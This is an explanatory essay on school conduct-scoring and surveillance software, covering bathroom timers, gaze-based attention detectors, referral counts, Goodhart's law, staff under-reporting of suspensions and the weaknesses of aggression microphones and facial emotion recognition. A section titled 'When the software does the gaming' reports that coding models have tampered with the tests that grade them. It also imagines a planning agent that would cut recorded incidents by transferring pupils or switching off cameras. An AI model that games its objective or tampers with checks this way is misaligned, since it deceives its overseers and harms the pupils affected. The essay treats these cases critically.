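Maria Mendes, a New York pupil, writes in *Why is My School Tracking Me When I Use the Bathroom?* that her teacher sets the timer for seven minutes or less, although the nearest bathroom can be a long walk away and the stalls are sometimes full. How long she takes therefore depends partly on the building. The school once phoned her mother to say she had spent too much time in the hall. Another time, someone signed out with her ID, and she got into trouble for leaving a lesson she had sat through. This is one pupil's account, on the website of a civil-liberties group she volunteers with, but Fox News also reported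 that pupils sign out under other people's names.

Schools limited bathroom visits long before they had software for it. Gehring (2004) reported that a New Jersey middle school limited pupils to 15 restroom visits a month after someone wrote bomb threats on the restroom walls. Parents were outraged, and the school dropped the limit. Parents could object because they knew the limit, which would be easier to miss on a software settings page.

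Newer products also interpret the data. GoGuardian's hall-pass software now runs a weekly AI scan that picks out unusually long passes, among other things, and ranks issues as high, medium or low risk, according to BriefGlance's *AI Joins the Hallway Patrol* (2026), which draws on the company's press release. Calling an unusually long pass "high risk" turns a statistical description into a suggestion that something is wrong, and the girl with the bladder condition could easily be flagged this way.

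### Does looking at the screen measure attention?

Some classroom software estimates attention from where a pupil looks or whether the pupil is active on screen. But looking away can be a sign of effort. In conversation, people look away mostly while they think and very little while they listen, according to *Gaze aversion as a cognitive load management strategy*. *Effects of social gaze on visual-spatial imagination* cites evidence that children answer questions better when they avert their gaze, and researchers have proposed that children do this deliberately in class. These findings are about looking away from faces rather than laptops, but a child who stares at the ceiling during a hard sum may well be working on it.

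People also differ in how much they look at a teacher. *Selective attention and sensitivity to auditory disturbances in a virtually real classroom* reports that participants in a virtual-reality classroom spent about 60% of each trial looking at the teacher, but some looked almost constantly and others less than 40% of the time. The study found no significant difference in gaze between people with and without an attention deficit disorder. This counts against using gaze as a proxy for attention, although the statistical evidence that the groups were alike was weak. Autistic participants in *Face-to-face interference in typical and atypical development* looked away more than usual while listening, so a gaze rule could penalise them for a feature of their disability.

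Pupils can also be active on screen without doing the assigned work. *Multimodal LLM-based approach for detecting Disengagement from Task Goal* describes pupils who plot points in the shape of a smiley face or type curse words instead of doing the maths. Activity logs can still be useful, and *Starting Seatwork Earlier as a Valid Measure* cites follow-up research in which time-based measures from learning software had predictive value. A measure that predicts outcomes across many pupils could reasonably prompt a teacher to check on one of them, but it does not establish that the pupil was idle at a particular time.

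The most detailed public record of building such a system concerns TimeBack, software that Alpha School's *Introducing TimeBack* presents as the next stage of its teaching model. Alpha is a chain of American private schools where AI software teaches academic lessons for about two hours a day. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that it has campuses in 17 states and Puerto Rico. Getting Smart's *So you can “Finish School” in 2 Hours a Day, Then What?* (2025) identifies Trilogy as the company behind Alpha and says TimeBack uses live video of the pupil to measure attention and try to improve it.

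Trilogy's *Release Notes* (2025) cover five months of work on detectors for "antipatterns", such as idling, socialising, leaving one's seat and looking away from the screen. The developers recommended a 15-second threshold for idling. In June they paused some tests while waiting for the customer to send new definitions of the antipatterns. By late September, the eyes-off-screen detector had reached 70% precision and 70% recall, meaning that three in ten of its flags were wrong and it missed three in ten real cases.

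People watched test videos and marked when each antipattern occurred, and those figures measure how well the software matches their judgments about where a child was looking. Even a perfect detector would not show whether the child was thinking. In an earlier test, the developers removed the sound from the videos, and the detectors missed many more cases. The detector for eyes off the screen depended most on sound, so it may have been picking up conversation as much as gaze.

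The results appear on a dashboard called the "Wastemeter", a name that implies waste from the outset. The notes describe reports and alerts rather than penalties, so whether TimeBack has any disciplinary authority depends on what adults do with the dashboard.

### Do past referrals measure a pupil's behaviour?

A pupil's count of office referrals depends partly on their teachers and school. A small group of teachers can write a third of all referrals. *A Descriptive Study of School Discipline Referrals in First Grade* found that children were more likely to receive a referral in schools that tracked referrals systematically. Schools with larger classes and more low-income pupils gave fewer referrals. A child who changed schools could therefore end up with a different record for the same behaviour.

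Still, referral counts carry some information about behaviour. In the same study, they predicted teachers' ratings of disruptive behaviour at the end of the year and, less strongly, parents' ratings. Many American schools decide how much support a pupil needs by using three bands: 0 to 1 referrals, 2 to 5, and 6 or more. *Concurrent Validity of Office Discipline Referrals and Cut Points* (2009) tested these bands and found strong correlations between referral counts and results from a standard questionnaire for teachers.

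The agreement between referrals and questionnaire answers is evidence of validity, but teachers supply both, so some of it may come from a shared opinion of the child. The weaker link with parents' ratings fits that explanation. Jacobs and Wallach warn about the same problem in criminal justice, where a risk score that counts arrests as crimes will agree closely with other scores that do the same.

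How good the evidence must be also depends on how the score is used. The bands are meant to direct help, and a child who gets unnecessary help loses little. A school that used six referrals as grounds for suspension would need much better evidence, particularly since the count reproduces any racial skew in the original reports.

A child with a low count can still be struggling. *Reporter Discrepancies in the Associations Between Mental Health Concerns and School Discipline* examined internalising problems, such as anxiety and withdrawal, in young people. After adjustment for earlier discipline, disruptive behaviour and other factors, most comparisons linked a one-standard-deviation increase in these problems to 9% to 27% lower odds of discipline over the next two years. A model that treats a clean record as a sign of wellbeing would tend to overlook these pupils.

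### What the total leaves out

Under a rule that deducts 10 points for a shove, the boy who shoved someone in the corridor loses 10 points whether he tripped or planned it all morning. He loses the same 10 points if the other boy kicked him first, or if he apologised at lunch and the two are friends again.

Schools can adjust for age to some extent. Blackbaud ties its thresholds to school levels, so younger children can have a different limit. Schools can also exempt a disabled pupil from a timer, but only if someone knows about the disability and remembers to change the setting. A teenager may not want to tell every teacher about a bladder problem.

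A designer could add more boxes to the form, such as "provoked" or "apologised". But an adult would still have to find out whether a child was provoked and decide how much that excuses, using the discretion that the score was supposed to remove.

### The case for writing the rule down

Still, anyone can check the 100-point score for flaws, which is a great advantage over a teacher's instincts. The girl's mother could read the rule, work out why her daughter lost the 40 points and ask the school for a grace period. She couldn't do the same with a teacher's private sense of what counts as a rude tone. If the school agrees to a grace period, it helps every pupil with the same problem.

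Designers also value consistency. In *Best practices for using AI to support classroom behavior*, written for the vendor SchoolAI, Taylor (2025) argues that pupils get confused when staff send mixed messages about what they expect. The wide range of penalties that Lee and colleagues found for offences of the same class supports this complaint. A fixed scale of penalties would end that particular unfairness, and pupils would know the penalty for an offence before they committed it.

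This is a good argument for written rules, though it applies less well to many of the products on sale. Families can only inspect a rule that the school shows them, and in Class Charts only school administrators can create the events that trigger automatic actions. The software can also only treat incidents consistently once they have been recorded. If one teacher logs every whisper and another logs nothing, the software will apply the same tariff to very different records.

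Detectors that use language models are harder to inspect. Trilogy's developers could define "eyes off screen", but they still had to build a way to view the model's reasoning to handle unusual cases. A parent who wanted to dispute a flag would need access to that reasoning as well as the definition.

Automatic penalties can receive less scrutiny than those a teacher gives. Bromcom, another British school records system, has a tick box that requires authorisation for detentions, but it covers only those staff enter by hand, not those the software gives automatically after a recorded incident.

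## How are conduct scores gamed?

Once a score leads to rewards or penalties, people have a reason to improve it, and behaving better is only one way to do that. Gaming a score means improving it without improving what it should measure. For example, a pupil can game an attention score by staring at the blackboard while daydreaming, and a deputy head can game the school's suspension figures by sending a boy home without recording it.

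### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. This is often summarized as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem independently and probably earlier. Campbell also warned that heavy reliance on an indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". If a district judges principals by their suspension counts, we should therefore expect the counts to become less informative, as Goodhart described, and discipline itself to get worse, as Campbell warned.

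*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it is used as a target. One of them, regressional Goodhart, comes from noise. Suppose pupils average 100 conduct points, and half the variation between them comes from how often their teachers remember to log points. If conduct and noise both follow a bell curve, a girl with 140 points has most likely earned about 120 through her conduct. A prize for the top scorer will probably go to a well-behaved child, but often not to the best-behaved one.

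Errors in a conduct score do more damage when a few of them are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher score can go with a worse result among the top scorers. If a school let parents buy unlimited conduct points, for example, the children with the very highest scores could behave worse than other top scorers.

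Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the normal range fails at the extremes. A school with 20 suspensions is probably calmer than a similar one with 40, but a school with none may have stopped recording them. New Jersey reported that 0% of Newark's pupils received in-school suspensions in 2016–17, when schools across the state gave them to nearly 53,000 pupils. Chalkbeat's *In Newark, reporting lapses hide thousands of student suspensions from public view* (2018) notes that Newark's figure was 3% in federal data for the previous year.

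In causal Goodhart, someone changes a measure without changing the goal it is meant to track. For example, pupils who enjoy their lessons may spend little time in the corridors. If a school refuses more requests for hall passes, corridor time will fall, but pupils won't enjoy their lessons any more.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone games a measure because their goals differ from those of the people who set it. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. If a school gave points for handing in litter, pupils might take rubbish out of the bins to hand in.

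### Why a pupil would fake attention

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a person who divides a fixed amount of effort between several activities. The evaluator can't see the effort, so they combine several measures affected by it into a score. The person divides their effort to get the highest score.

Suppose a pupil has 10 units of effort to use in a lesson, and a camera gives her 1 point for each unit she puts into concentrating and 3 points for each unit she puts into looking attentive. She earns 10 points if she only concentrates and 30 if she only tries to look attentive, so she gets the highest score by putting all her effort into looking attentive.

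Making the camera score worth twice as much wouldn't help, because it would double both rewards. The school needs a second measure that attending also improves, such as a short quiz. Say that each unit of attending adds 3 quiz points as well as the 1 camera point, while a unit spent copying a neighbour's answers adds 3 quiz points and nothing else. The pupil's best choice then depends on the weights:

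| Points per unit of effort | Camera only | Camera and quiz count equally | Camera counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking attentive | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Copying quiz answers | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Attending | 1 | 4 | 5 |

With equal weights, attending raises the score most because it improves both measures at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that equal weights can favor honest effort even if cheating beats it on every measure taken separately. In their example, a unit of effort gains a student 3 points on the test by cheating, 3 points on the homework by copying, or 2 points on each by studying. If the test and homework count equally, studying gains more, by 4 points to 3.

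But suppose that copying gets easier and earns 6 quiz points per unit. The pupil could replace one unit of attending with a third of a unit of looking attentive and half a unit of copying. Her camera and quiz results would stay the same, and she would have a sixth of a unit left over to raise her score further. No choice of weights can fix this, and neither can a more complicated formula, so long as better results on the measures never lower the score. The school has to change what it measures or make cheating harder, for instance by moving the desks apart.

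In the model, pupils know the scoring rule, respond to it perfectly and care only about the score. Real pupils often have to guess the rule, and *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to cover this. Keeping the rule secret is still a poor defence against gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can work out a rule from its decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders. They also cite Virginia Eubanks's argument that families may avoid food stamps or public housing if using them counts towards a child-welfare risk score. Similarly, a school that treated visits to the counsellor as a warning sign could discourage pupils from going.

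### Pupils under the cameras at Hangzhou No. 11

In May 2018, Hangzhou No. 11, a high school in eastern China, unveiled a classroom camera system developed with the surveillance company Hikvision. *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a report by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, describes how it worked. The software looked for seven emotions and six behaviours, and a screen near the teacher's desk gave each pupil an A, B or C. Twenty minutes into the lesson, the screen also listed the inattentive pupils.

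ARTICLE 19 found that some pupils monitored by classroom cameras had learned to stare straight ahead, which made the software rate them as focused. One pupil told a reporter that classmates did not dare nap or yawn for fear of a penalty. They concentrated on staying awake until the break and then slept on their desks, according to Caixin Global's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019). Pupils in Hangzhou noticed that attentive classmates sometimes got a C.

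Zhang Haopeng, who runs a rival vendor called Hanwang Education, was not worried about pupils pretending to pay attention. Zhang told the reporter that anyone can pretend for an hour or two, but that a pupil who could do it for eight hours a day would deserve respect, and that the act might one day become a habit. But staring at a blackboard probably takes much less effort than paying attention, which weakens this argument.

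Trying to catch pupils who fake attention can make things worse. ARTICLE 19 describes software from another Chinese company, Taigusys, that sorts pupils into types, including a "falsely earnest type" who listens attentively but gets bad grades. That label would also fit a child who is trying hard and finds the subject difficult.

The evidence from Hangzhou is thin. The school said it had tested the system on only two classes, reporters spoke to a handful of pupils, and nobody seems to have measured whether pupils learned more or less. Monash Lens' *The future of EdTech in schools* (2019) warns that many stories about Chinese classroom technology turned out to be isolated examples, sales pitches or misreporting. The school later stopped scoring facial expressions and said it would mark pupils down only for lying on their desks.

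### Suspensions off the books

The best-documented gaming of school discipline is by adults. Public schools in Washington, DC, said that suspensions had fallen by 40% in two years, from 11,078 in 2013–14 to 6,695 in 2015–16. The Washington Post then examined attendance records and found that at least seven of the district's 18 high schools had kept pupils out for misbehaviour without recording a suspension, according to *DC high schools under-reporting suspension numbers* (Augenstein, 2017). Staff marked some of these pupils as present, some as attending an "in-school activity" and others as absent without an excuse.

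*Lessons From Cooking the Books on Suspension Rates* (RealClearEducation, 2017) describes how some schools in effect kept two sets of books. Teachers received a daily email listing pupils they should not admit, but the official record differed. According to K-12 Dive, only 7% of the suspensions in Dunbar High School's emails appeared in the official system in the months the Washington Post checked. The district's chancellor stood by the reported fall in suspensions, which may be real, but those records can't show how large it was.

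The false entries could hurt pupils a second time. The National Women's Law Center's *How Many Girls of Color Are Really Pushed Out of School* describes a pupil who was summoned to truancy court because staff had wrongly marked her absent so many times. An unrecorded suspension also leaves a family with no official decision to appeal.

Staff in the district were under pressure to improve other numbers too. PBS's *DC's public schools go from success story to cautionary tale* reports that their salaries and job security depended on specific metrics. Investigators looking into the district's graduation rates found 4,000 changes to Dunbar's attendance records that marked absent pupils as present.

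The city's education agency, OSSE, later began comparing schools' discipline reports with their attendance data, according to its *2019-20 School Year LEA Discipline Data Collection Guidance*. This should catch suspensions that appear in the attendance register but not in the discipline report. It would presumably miss suspended pupils whom staff had marked as present, which was one of the original tricks.

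A study of San Francisco, described for Stanford by Panoo (2026), also found that schools may be sending young children home early or isolating them in hallways, often without recording it, while official suspensions decline. *Informal Classroom Discipline Is Hard to Track, Raising Big Equity Concerns* (Blad, 2026) adds that informal removal can range from sending a pupil to work in another classroom to pressing parents to change schools. A mother interviewed in a story that KTVZ carried had a dozen calls in one autumn saying that her son, who has ADHD, couldn't stay at school, and the school recorded none of them as suspensions.

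A falling suspension count doesn't prove gaming. In Massachusetts, out-of-school suspensions dropped from nearly 28,500 in 2018 to under 22,000 in 2025, after the state required schools to try alternatives first. CommonWealth Beacon raises the question of whether emergency removals have replaced them, though these affect only a small percentage of pupils. Stanford Center on Early Childhood's *Schools may be finding ways around suspension bans, Stanford research reveals* recommends requiring schools to report informal removals too. That would help, but it would also give principals a reason to keep another number low.

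Conduct software depends on teachers to log incidents. If 15 points trigger an automatic suspension, a teacher who thinks the penalty unfair can choose not to log the incident that would take a pupil to 15. This may be kind to the child, but it makes the record less accurate and helps only the pupils that teacher wants to spare.

### What vendors can choose

Vendors want their products to look good to schools, and the easiest numbers to advertise may have little to do with whether a product works. A Hanwang technician told Caixin Global that Hikvision's system was unimpressive because it scanned a class only 80 times in a 40-minute lesson, while Hanwang's scanned it 2,400 times. More scans don't make the labels more accurate, and software that mistakes thinking for daydreaming will make that mistake more often if it scans more.

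Precise figures can be similarly appealing. In Sixth Tone's *Camera Above the Classroom*, Zhang shows off a report stating that one pupil spent 94.08% of class time focusing. The two decimal places make the figure look carefully measured, but they come from dividing one count by another.

Vendors can also set the scale. Ovopark, a company that makes facial-recognition products for shops, has a display that scores shoppers' attractiveness and gives bigger discounts to those with higher scores. A sales manager told a reporter that the company had adjusted the scoring so that customers would not score too low. A school vendor could use the same freedom to make conduct appear to improve after a purchase, for example by raising the threshold for a flag each term. The evidence that school vendors do this is much weaker than the evidence of gaming by staff, and the incentive alone doesn't prove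 that they do.

### When the software does the gaming

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its objective in ways its designers did not want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that if good answers tend to be longer because they contain more information, a language model that learns to maximise a score based on such answers may start to write longer answers that are no better. The models in that study were too weak to manipulate the score on purpose, but researchers have since caught coding models tampering with the tests that grade their work.

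None of this research was about schools, so applying it to them is extrapolation. Imagine a school of 1,000 pupils that records 600 incidents a term, 300 of which involve the same 50 pupils. The head asks a planning system how to minimise recorded incidents. Mentoring those 50 pupils might cut their incidents by a fifth, which would lower the total by 60. Transferring them all to another school would lower it by 300, and so would switching off cameras that supply half the reports. Even a simple spreadsheet that only compared totals would recommend the transfers or switching off the cameras.

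The head could forbid both. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that optimisation amplifies even slight differences between what people ask for and what they want. The system's next-best option might be to send difficult pupils home at noon, or to relabel fights as horseplay. The Washington principals found options like these without a computer, and a system that can search thousands of possible changes is likely to find more.

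Testing the system on last year's records would not reveal the problem, because the system can't change what staff have already written down. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* makes the same criticism of standard tests, which miss effects that appear only once an algorithm starts to change its surroundings.

Most current school products couldn't behave this way because they apply fixed rules or pass information to staff, and don't search for ways to hit a target. The danger would arise if a school gave a capable AI agent control over timetables, cameras or records and judged it by the incident count.

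### A conduct count that seems to help

The Good Behavior Game, a classroom exercise more than 50 years old, is a test case for the claim that every conduct measure fails once it becomes a target. A teacher divides the class into teams and counts how often each team breaks a few rules. The English version has four rules, including working quietly and leaving one's seat only with permission. Every team with four or fewer rule breaks wins a reward, so the count is a conduct score with a threshold, much like those in school software.

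*Playing the long game* (Troncoso and Humphrey, 2021) counts 14 randomised trials of the Good Behavior Game during the normal school day. Typical effects on outcomes such as conduct problems and relations with classmates are 0.10 to 0.20 standard deviations, which is small but worthwhile given the game's low cost.

The English trial was less encouraging. After two years, it showed no improvement in reading or behaviour among 3,084 children in 77 schools, who were six or seven at the start. Troncoso and Humphrey followed the children for two more years and found that the game had reduced concentration problems over time. Children at risk of conduct problems also became more helpful and cooperative. But the game had no clear effect on disruptive behaviour, the outcome that interested the researchers most.

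*The PAX Good Behavior Game*, a review that favours the programme, describes a Canadian trial in 197 schools. First-graders who had played a version of the game got significantly better ratings from their teachers at the end of the year. In *Classroom effects of a preventive behavioral management program*, Djamnezhad, Bergström and colleagues (2025) tested the programme in five schools in Malmö, Sweden. Conduct in class and time on task changed in the right direction, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Conduct in the schools' common areas did not improve.

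These trials judged whether the game worked by measures other than its own count. In Malmö, the researchers sent observers who did not know which classes were playing, and asked schools to keep the observers away from game sessions. Children who behaved only while their teacher was holding the point cards would therefore not have improved the observers' results. Most of the other evidence comes from teachers, who knew whether they had been running the game and may have rated their pupils generously. The trials provide just enough evidence to reject the claim that every conduct measure fails.

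The low stakes probably help limit cheating. English classes played for about 15 minutes, once or twice a week, and the Malmö prizes were things like a favourite activity or a small item. A bad session doesn't count against a child in the next one, let alone lead to a suspension, so neither pupils nor teachers gain much by cheating.

Teachers in Malmö also gave rewards to groups. They split the pupils who broke rules most often across different teams, and discreetly took a card from a team when one of its members broke a rule. All the teams could win, so nobody gained from another team's failure. However, group rewards may lead classmates to turn on a child who keeps losing the team's cards.

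The teacher is also in the room and can see why something happened. Education researcher He Shanyun of Zhejiang University told Caixin Global that a pupil with his head in his desk might be looking for a pen. A teacher can ask him what he is doing. She can also ask him about the lesson, and an answer is much harder to fake than a steady gaze.

None of these trials tested the three features separately. In the English control schools, every teacher surveyed already monitored behaviour and two-thirds used group rewards at least weekly, so the trial compared the game with ordinary classrooms that used many of the same practices.

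A teacher's presence and low official stakes do not seem to be enough to prevent gaming. At Hangzhou No. 11, there was a teacher in the room, and one teacher said they had never criticised a pupil because of the screen. But the pupils could see their grades on display and expected to be penalised for bad ones. He Shanyun thought pupils would perform less for the cameras if schools did not tie the results to rewards or discipline, though pupils would also have to believe that the results had no such consequences.

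## Can software recognise anger or aggression in a child?

The cameras at Hangzhou No. 11 used affect recognition, which is software that infers emotion from a person's face, voice, posture or physiology. Some American schools have bought an audio version that uses ceiling microphones to detect "aggression" and alert staff. A correct alert may help an adult reach a fight before anyone gets hurt, but a false one may lead the adult to confront a child for laughing.

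### A loud voice, an angry child and a punch

Vendors tend to claim all at once that their software detects a signal (a loud, strained voice), infers a state (anger) and predicts an act (violence). ProPublica's *The Unproven, Invasive Surveillance Technology Schools Are Using to Monitor Students* (2019) quotes marketing material from Louroe Electronics, a Californian company that sells aggression-detecting microphones. In it, the company promised that security officers could "engage antagonistic individuals immediately, resolving the conflict before it turns into physical violence". A microphone only picks up sound, so the software has to infer that someone is antagonistic and predict that violence will follow.

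To show that software detects strained voices, a tester can play it recordings and compare its output with the judgment of trained listeners. To show that it recognises anger, the tester also has to find out what the speaker felt, because a girl who sounds angry to a panel of adults may be rehearsing a play. The tester can ask the speaker or look at what had just happened to them.

Prediction is the hardest to test. A school would have to record what happened in the minutes after each alert and compare it with what happened in similar minutes without one. Even then, if a teacher hurries to a corridor and finds no fight, nobody can tell whether she prevented one. A better test would be to switch the alerts on in randomly chosen schools, leave them off in others, and count injuries in both groups.

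Software can correctly detect that a child's voice is loud and strained but wrongly conclude that the child is angry or aggressive. A girl whose friend drops an ice cube down her shirt may shriek like this even though she is enjoying herself and nobody is about to hit anyone.

### How a microphone detects "aggression"

ProPublica tested a Louroe microphone with software from a Dutch company, Sound Intelligence. Kao and Gillum's *Methodology*, a companion article by the journalists who ran the test, explains how the software works. Dozens of times a second, it takes a short slice of sound, called a frame, and calculates how the frame's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. A machine-learning model uses the result to score the frame for aggression from 0 to 1. Engineers trained the model on frames they had labelled as aggressive or non-aggressive. If the score stays above a threshold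 for long enough, the device alerts the school's security staff.

If the threshold is 0.6 and the minimum time is half a second, a cough that scores 0.8 for a fifth of a second has no effect, but a coughing fit that stays at 0.7 for a second triggers an alert.

The model doesn't analyse the words people say. It doesn't use volume either, because volume depends on how far away the speaker is. A separate setting determines how far a sound must rise above the background noise. A school can adjust that setting, the minimum time and the general sensitivity, but it can't change which kinds of sound the model associates with aggression. If the model classifies laughter as aggression, the school can only make the device less sensitive to all sounds, so it will also miss more real shouting.

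ProPublica reported that patients' loud voices and slamming cash registers kept setting off the detectors at the Valley Hospital in New Jersey, so staff lowered the sensitivity. The system then raised no alert when a man screamed and pounded a desk, and six security officers eventually had to respond.

### ProPublica's test in two high schools

Kao and Gillum recorded 40 pupils aged 15 to 18, with 26 at a school in Queens, New York, and 14 at a school in Westport, Connecticut. They put the microphone in the ceiling, as the manufacturer advised, and collected more than three hours of sound. The pupils played games such as Pictionary in groups, then worked in pairs to act out comic strips about fear, frustration and anger, sing songs, and try to scream aggressively.

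The detector triggered 565 times during the group sessions, which lasted about two hours and included no aggression, real or acted. Shouts and screams caused 402 of these false alarms, loud discussion 75, laughter 43 and cheering 42. Security staff would have received fewer alerts, because the device sends only one notification when several alarms come close together.

For the pair sessions, two people listened to each scream or shout and decided whether a reasonable school administrator would be concerned enough to investigate. A third person settled disagreements.

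| Sound in the pair sessions | Number | Triggered the detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scream or shout | 65 | 30 | 46% |
| Coughing | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Non-aggressive scream or shout | 50 | 17 | 34% |
| Laughter | 54 | 16 | 30% |
| Singing | 16 | 3 | 19% |

The detector missed more than half of the aggressive screams and shouts. It responded to them only slightly more often than to the non-aggressive ones, and in a sample of this size the difference could easily be due to chance.

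Many of the missed screams were high-pitched shrieks. Ordinary speech also triggered the detector 27 times, and the speaker was always a girl. Two girls regularly set it off by talking, laughing or singing. Anger that the pupils expressed quietly, without strain in their voices, did not trigger it.

Shae Morgan, an audiologist at the University of Louisville, told ProPublica that these results were unsurprising. Happy, excited speech shares many features with "hot anger", while "cold anger" is quiet and detached. Schools buy the microphone partly because they fear shootings, but Jillian Peterson, a criminologist, said that mass shooters tend to be quiet beforehand. A Louroe representative had told a ProPublica reporter that the microphone could prevent the next school shooting, but the company later said the device wasn't designed to find quiet killers.

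Sound Intelligence's chief executive, Derek van der Vorst, accepted that the detector responds to rough tones and said he "guarantees 100%" that it will sometimes misjudge innocent behaviour. But he was more worried about missing signs of violence, and argued that the system gives staff a valuable early warning. He cited a Florida hospital, where an official said the software had detected aggressive behaviour before staff could press a panic button.

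Van der Vorst also questioned some of the missed screams, because very loud sounds can overwhelm a microphone and distort the recording. ProPublica retested pupils in a larger space, and many screams still failed to trigger an alarm. The company also suggested that the device may not process the highest frequencies, or that shrieks may resemble the baby cries its engineers had labelled as non-aggressive. If the second explanation is right, labelling baby cries this way to prevent false alarms made the detector miss teenagers' screams.

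The test used acted aggression and only 40 pupils, and Kao and Gillum say that their false-alarm rate does not represent the rate in daily use. They didn't compare the device with teachers, who also misread noise. Van der Vorst said that Louroe's microphones had older versions of the software than security cameras from the Swedish company Axis, which made up 90% of the detector's sales.

Rock Hill Schools in South Carolina had the software on Axis cameras, and pupils once set it off by loudly wishing friends a happy birthday. The schools' security director still thought the system was worth having if it got staff to a fight before the next punch. At Pinecrest Academy Horizon, a Nevada primary school with Louroe microphones, the installer knew of one alert from the aggression detector. It was useful, but it was set off by the victim, a child who screamed after a classmate bit them.

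### What schools can buy now

Halo, one of the main products now on sale, is a sensor that schools often install in bathrooms. Its maker, IPVideo, is part of Motorola Solutions. According to IPVideo's *Administrator Manual* (2024), administrators define "events" from one or more data sources, thresholds, timing and machine-learning algorithms. When an event occurs, Halo can email or text staff, send a message to another security system, play a sound or flash a light. The manual's introduction lists aggression as something Halo detects, but an almost identical sentence in a later technical statement uses the word "shouting" instead.

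Schools' descriptions suggest that Halo's "aggression" alert detects something closer to shouting. Wenatchee School District's *Health and Safety Sensors* explains that the sensor learns the normal sound level and sends an "aggression" alert when the noise stays above a threshold for a set time. By that description, Halo uses less information than the 2019 detector, which measured the quality of a voice. Pupils celebrating a goal could trigger the alert as easily as pupils fighting.

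Williams reports in *Hillsborough County high schools roll out AI-powered bathroom sensors to detect vaping* that a Florida district was installing Halo in all 29 of its public high schools. The sensor learns each bathroom's normal noise over about two weeks, including busy periods, which should reduce false alarms. But if it treats a rowdy bathroom as normal, a pupil in trouble there would presumably have to scream louder to get help. The principal of one pilot school said that alerts of all kinds went off constantly at first and then slowed, partly because adults began standing near the bathrooms. Pupils there said the bathrooms were less crowded and more comfortable, which may be largely due to the extra supervision.

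Motorola's other brands describe the same sensor in different ways. Avigilon's *Vape Detectors for Any Environment* lists its audio data as "only decibel readings". Pelco's *An all-in-one smart sensor for added safety* says it detects "aggression and bullying" through keywords and sound recognition. Bullying can consist of weeks of whispered insults, so a device would need far more than a noise level to recognise it. On a page about a school district that uses Halo, Pelco adds that the data "helps inform discipline". In a fact sheet for the newest model, Avigilon (2026) promises to detect loud noises, screams and gunshots, but doesn't mention aggression.

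Schools have little independent evidence for judging these claims. PCQuest's *HALO smart sensor* (2026) describes a magazine's hands-on test in a controlled room, which can't show how the sensor performs in a crowded school bathroom. There seems to be no test as detailed as ProPublica's for any audio detector now on sale. Ray and Boitey conclude that schools often adopt surveillance tools without evidence that the tools work reliably. They want vendors to publish error rates and pay for third-party testing before a district buys anything.

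### Do faces reveal anger?

Software that detects anger, unlike software that detects shouting, requires a theory of emotion. Most of the research concerns faces, and psychologists disagree about it. The dispute also matters to lawmakers, since the European Union has banned most software that infers emotions in schools.

According to the older view, anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness each have a facial expression that people everywhere share. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes a famous experiment supporting this view. Researchers asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look in situations such as the death of their child. Americans identified the expressions very accurately, and the Papua New Guineans reliably recognised Americans' poses.

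Five scientists led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett challenged this view in a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They examined more than 1,000 published findings, according to APS's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. Their criteria included reliability, specificity and generality. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific sign if people rarely scowl when they are not angry. It is a general sign if both hold across cultures, ages and situations.

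Software that treats a scowl as a sign of anger can make two kinds of mistake. If angry pupils often keep a straight face, the scowl is an unreliable sign and the software will miss their anger. If pupils also scowl at a hard sum or a bright window, the scowl isn't specific to anger, and the software will wrongly label some pupils as angry. Poor specificity is the greater danger in discipline because it leads to false accusations.

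The review concluded that the evidence did not support the common belief that facial movements readily reveal what someone feels. Neuroscience News' *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science* reports that software might therefore detect the movements of a face, but not their psychological meaning.

Later work on actors supports this conclusion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Anger wasn't among them. People who rated the photographs also changed their judgments when they saw the accompanying scenarios.

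In a well-known example from Barrett's *Context Reconsidered*, a close-up of a woman's face seems to show distress or rage, but the full photograph shows the tennis player Serena Williams celebrating a victory. Song, Curtis and Aragón (2021) studied this kind of mismatch in South Korea and the United States in *Anger and Sadness Expressions Situated in Both Positive and Negative Contexts*. The "anger" expression they examined includes clenched fists, a furrowed brow and bared teeth, all of which a teacher might see at a school football match.

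Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and others have found much more regularity in how faces express emotion. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) is based on 45,231 webcam recordings of people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, reacting to 2,185 short videos. The participants also reported what they felt, and their facial expressions predicted at least 12 distinct kinds of emotional experience. This seriously challenges the view that faces carry hardly any information about feelings.

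However, the result depends heavily on averaging. The researchers measured their predictions with correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they averaged many people's facial reactions to a video, the correlation with the emotions that viewers typically reported was 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With a recording of one person, it fell to 0.26 and 0.14.

A school could perhaps average facial expressions across many pupils to find out whether an assembly was boring. Discipline, however, concerns one child on one occasion, and even the more optimistic researchers say that a single expression gives only modest information. The lower figures come from predicting what the average viewer felt, so they don't directly measure how well software can read one person's feelings, but they still give little reason to trust a judgement based on a single scowl.

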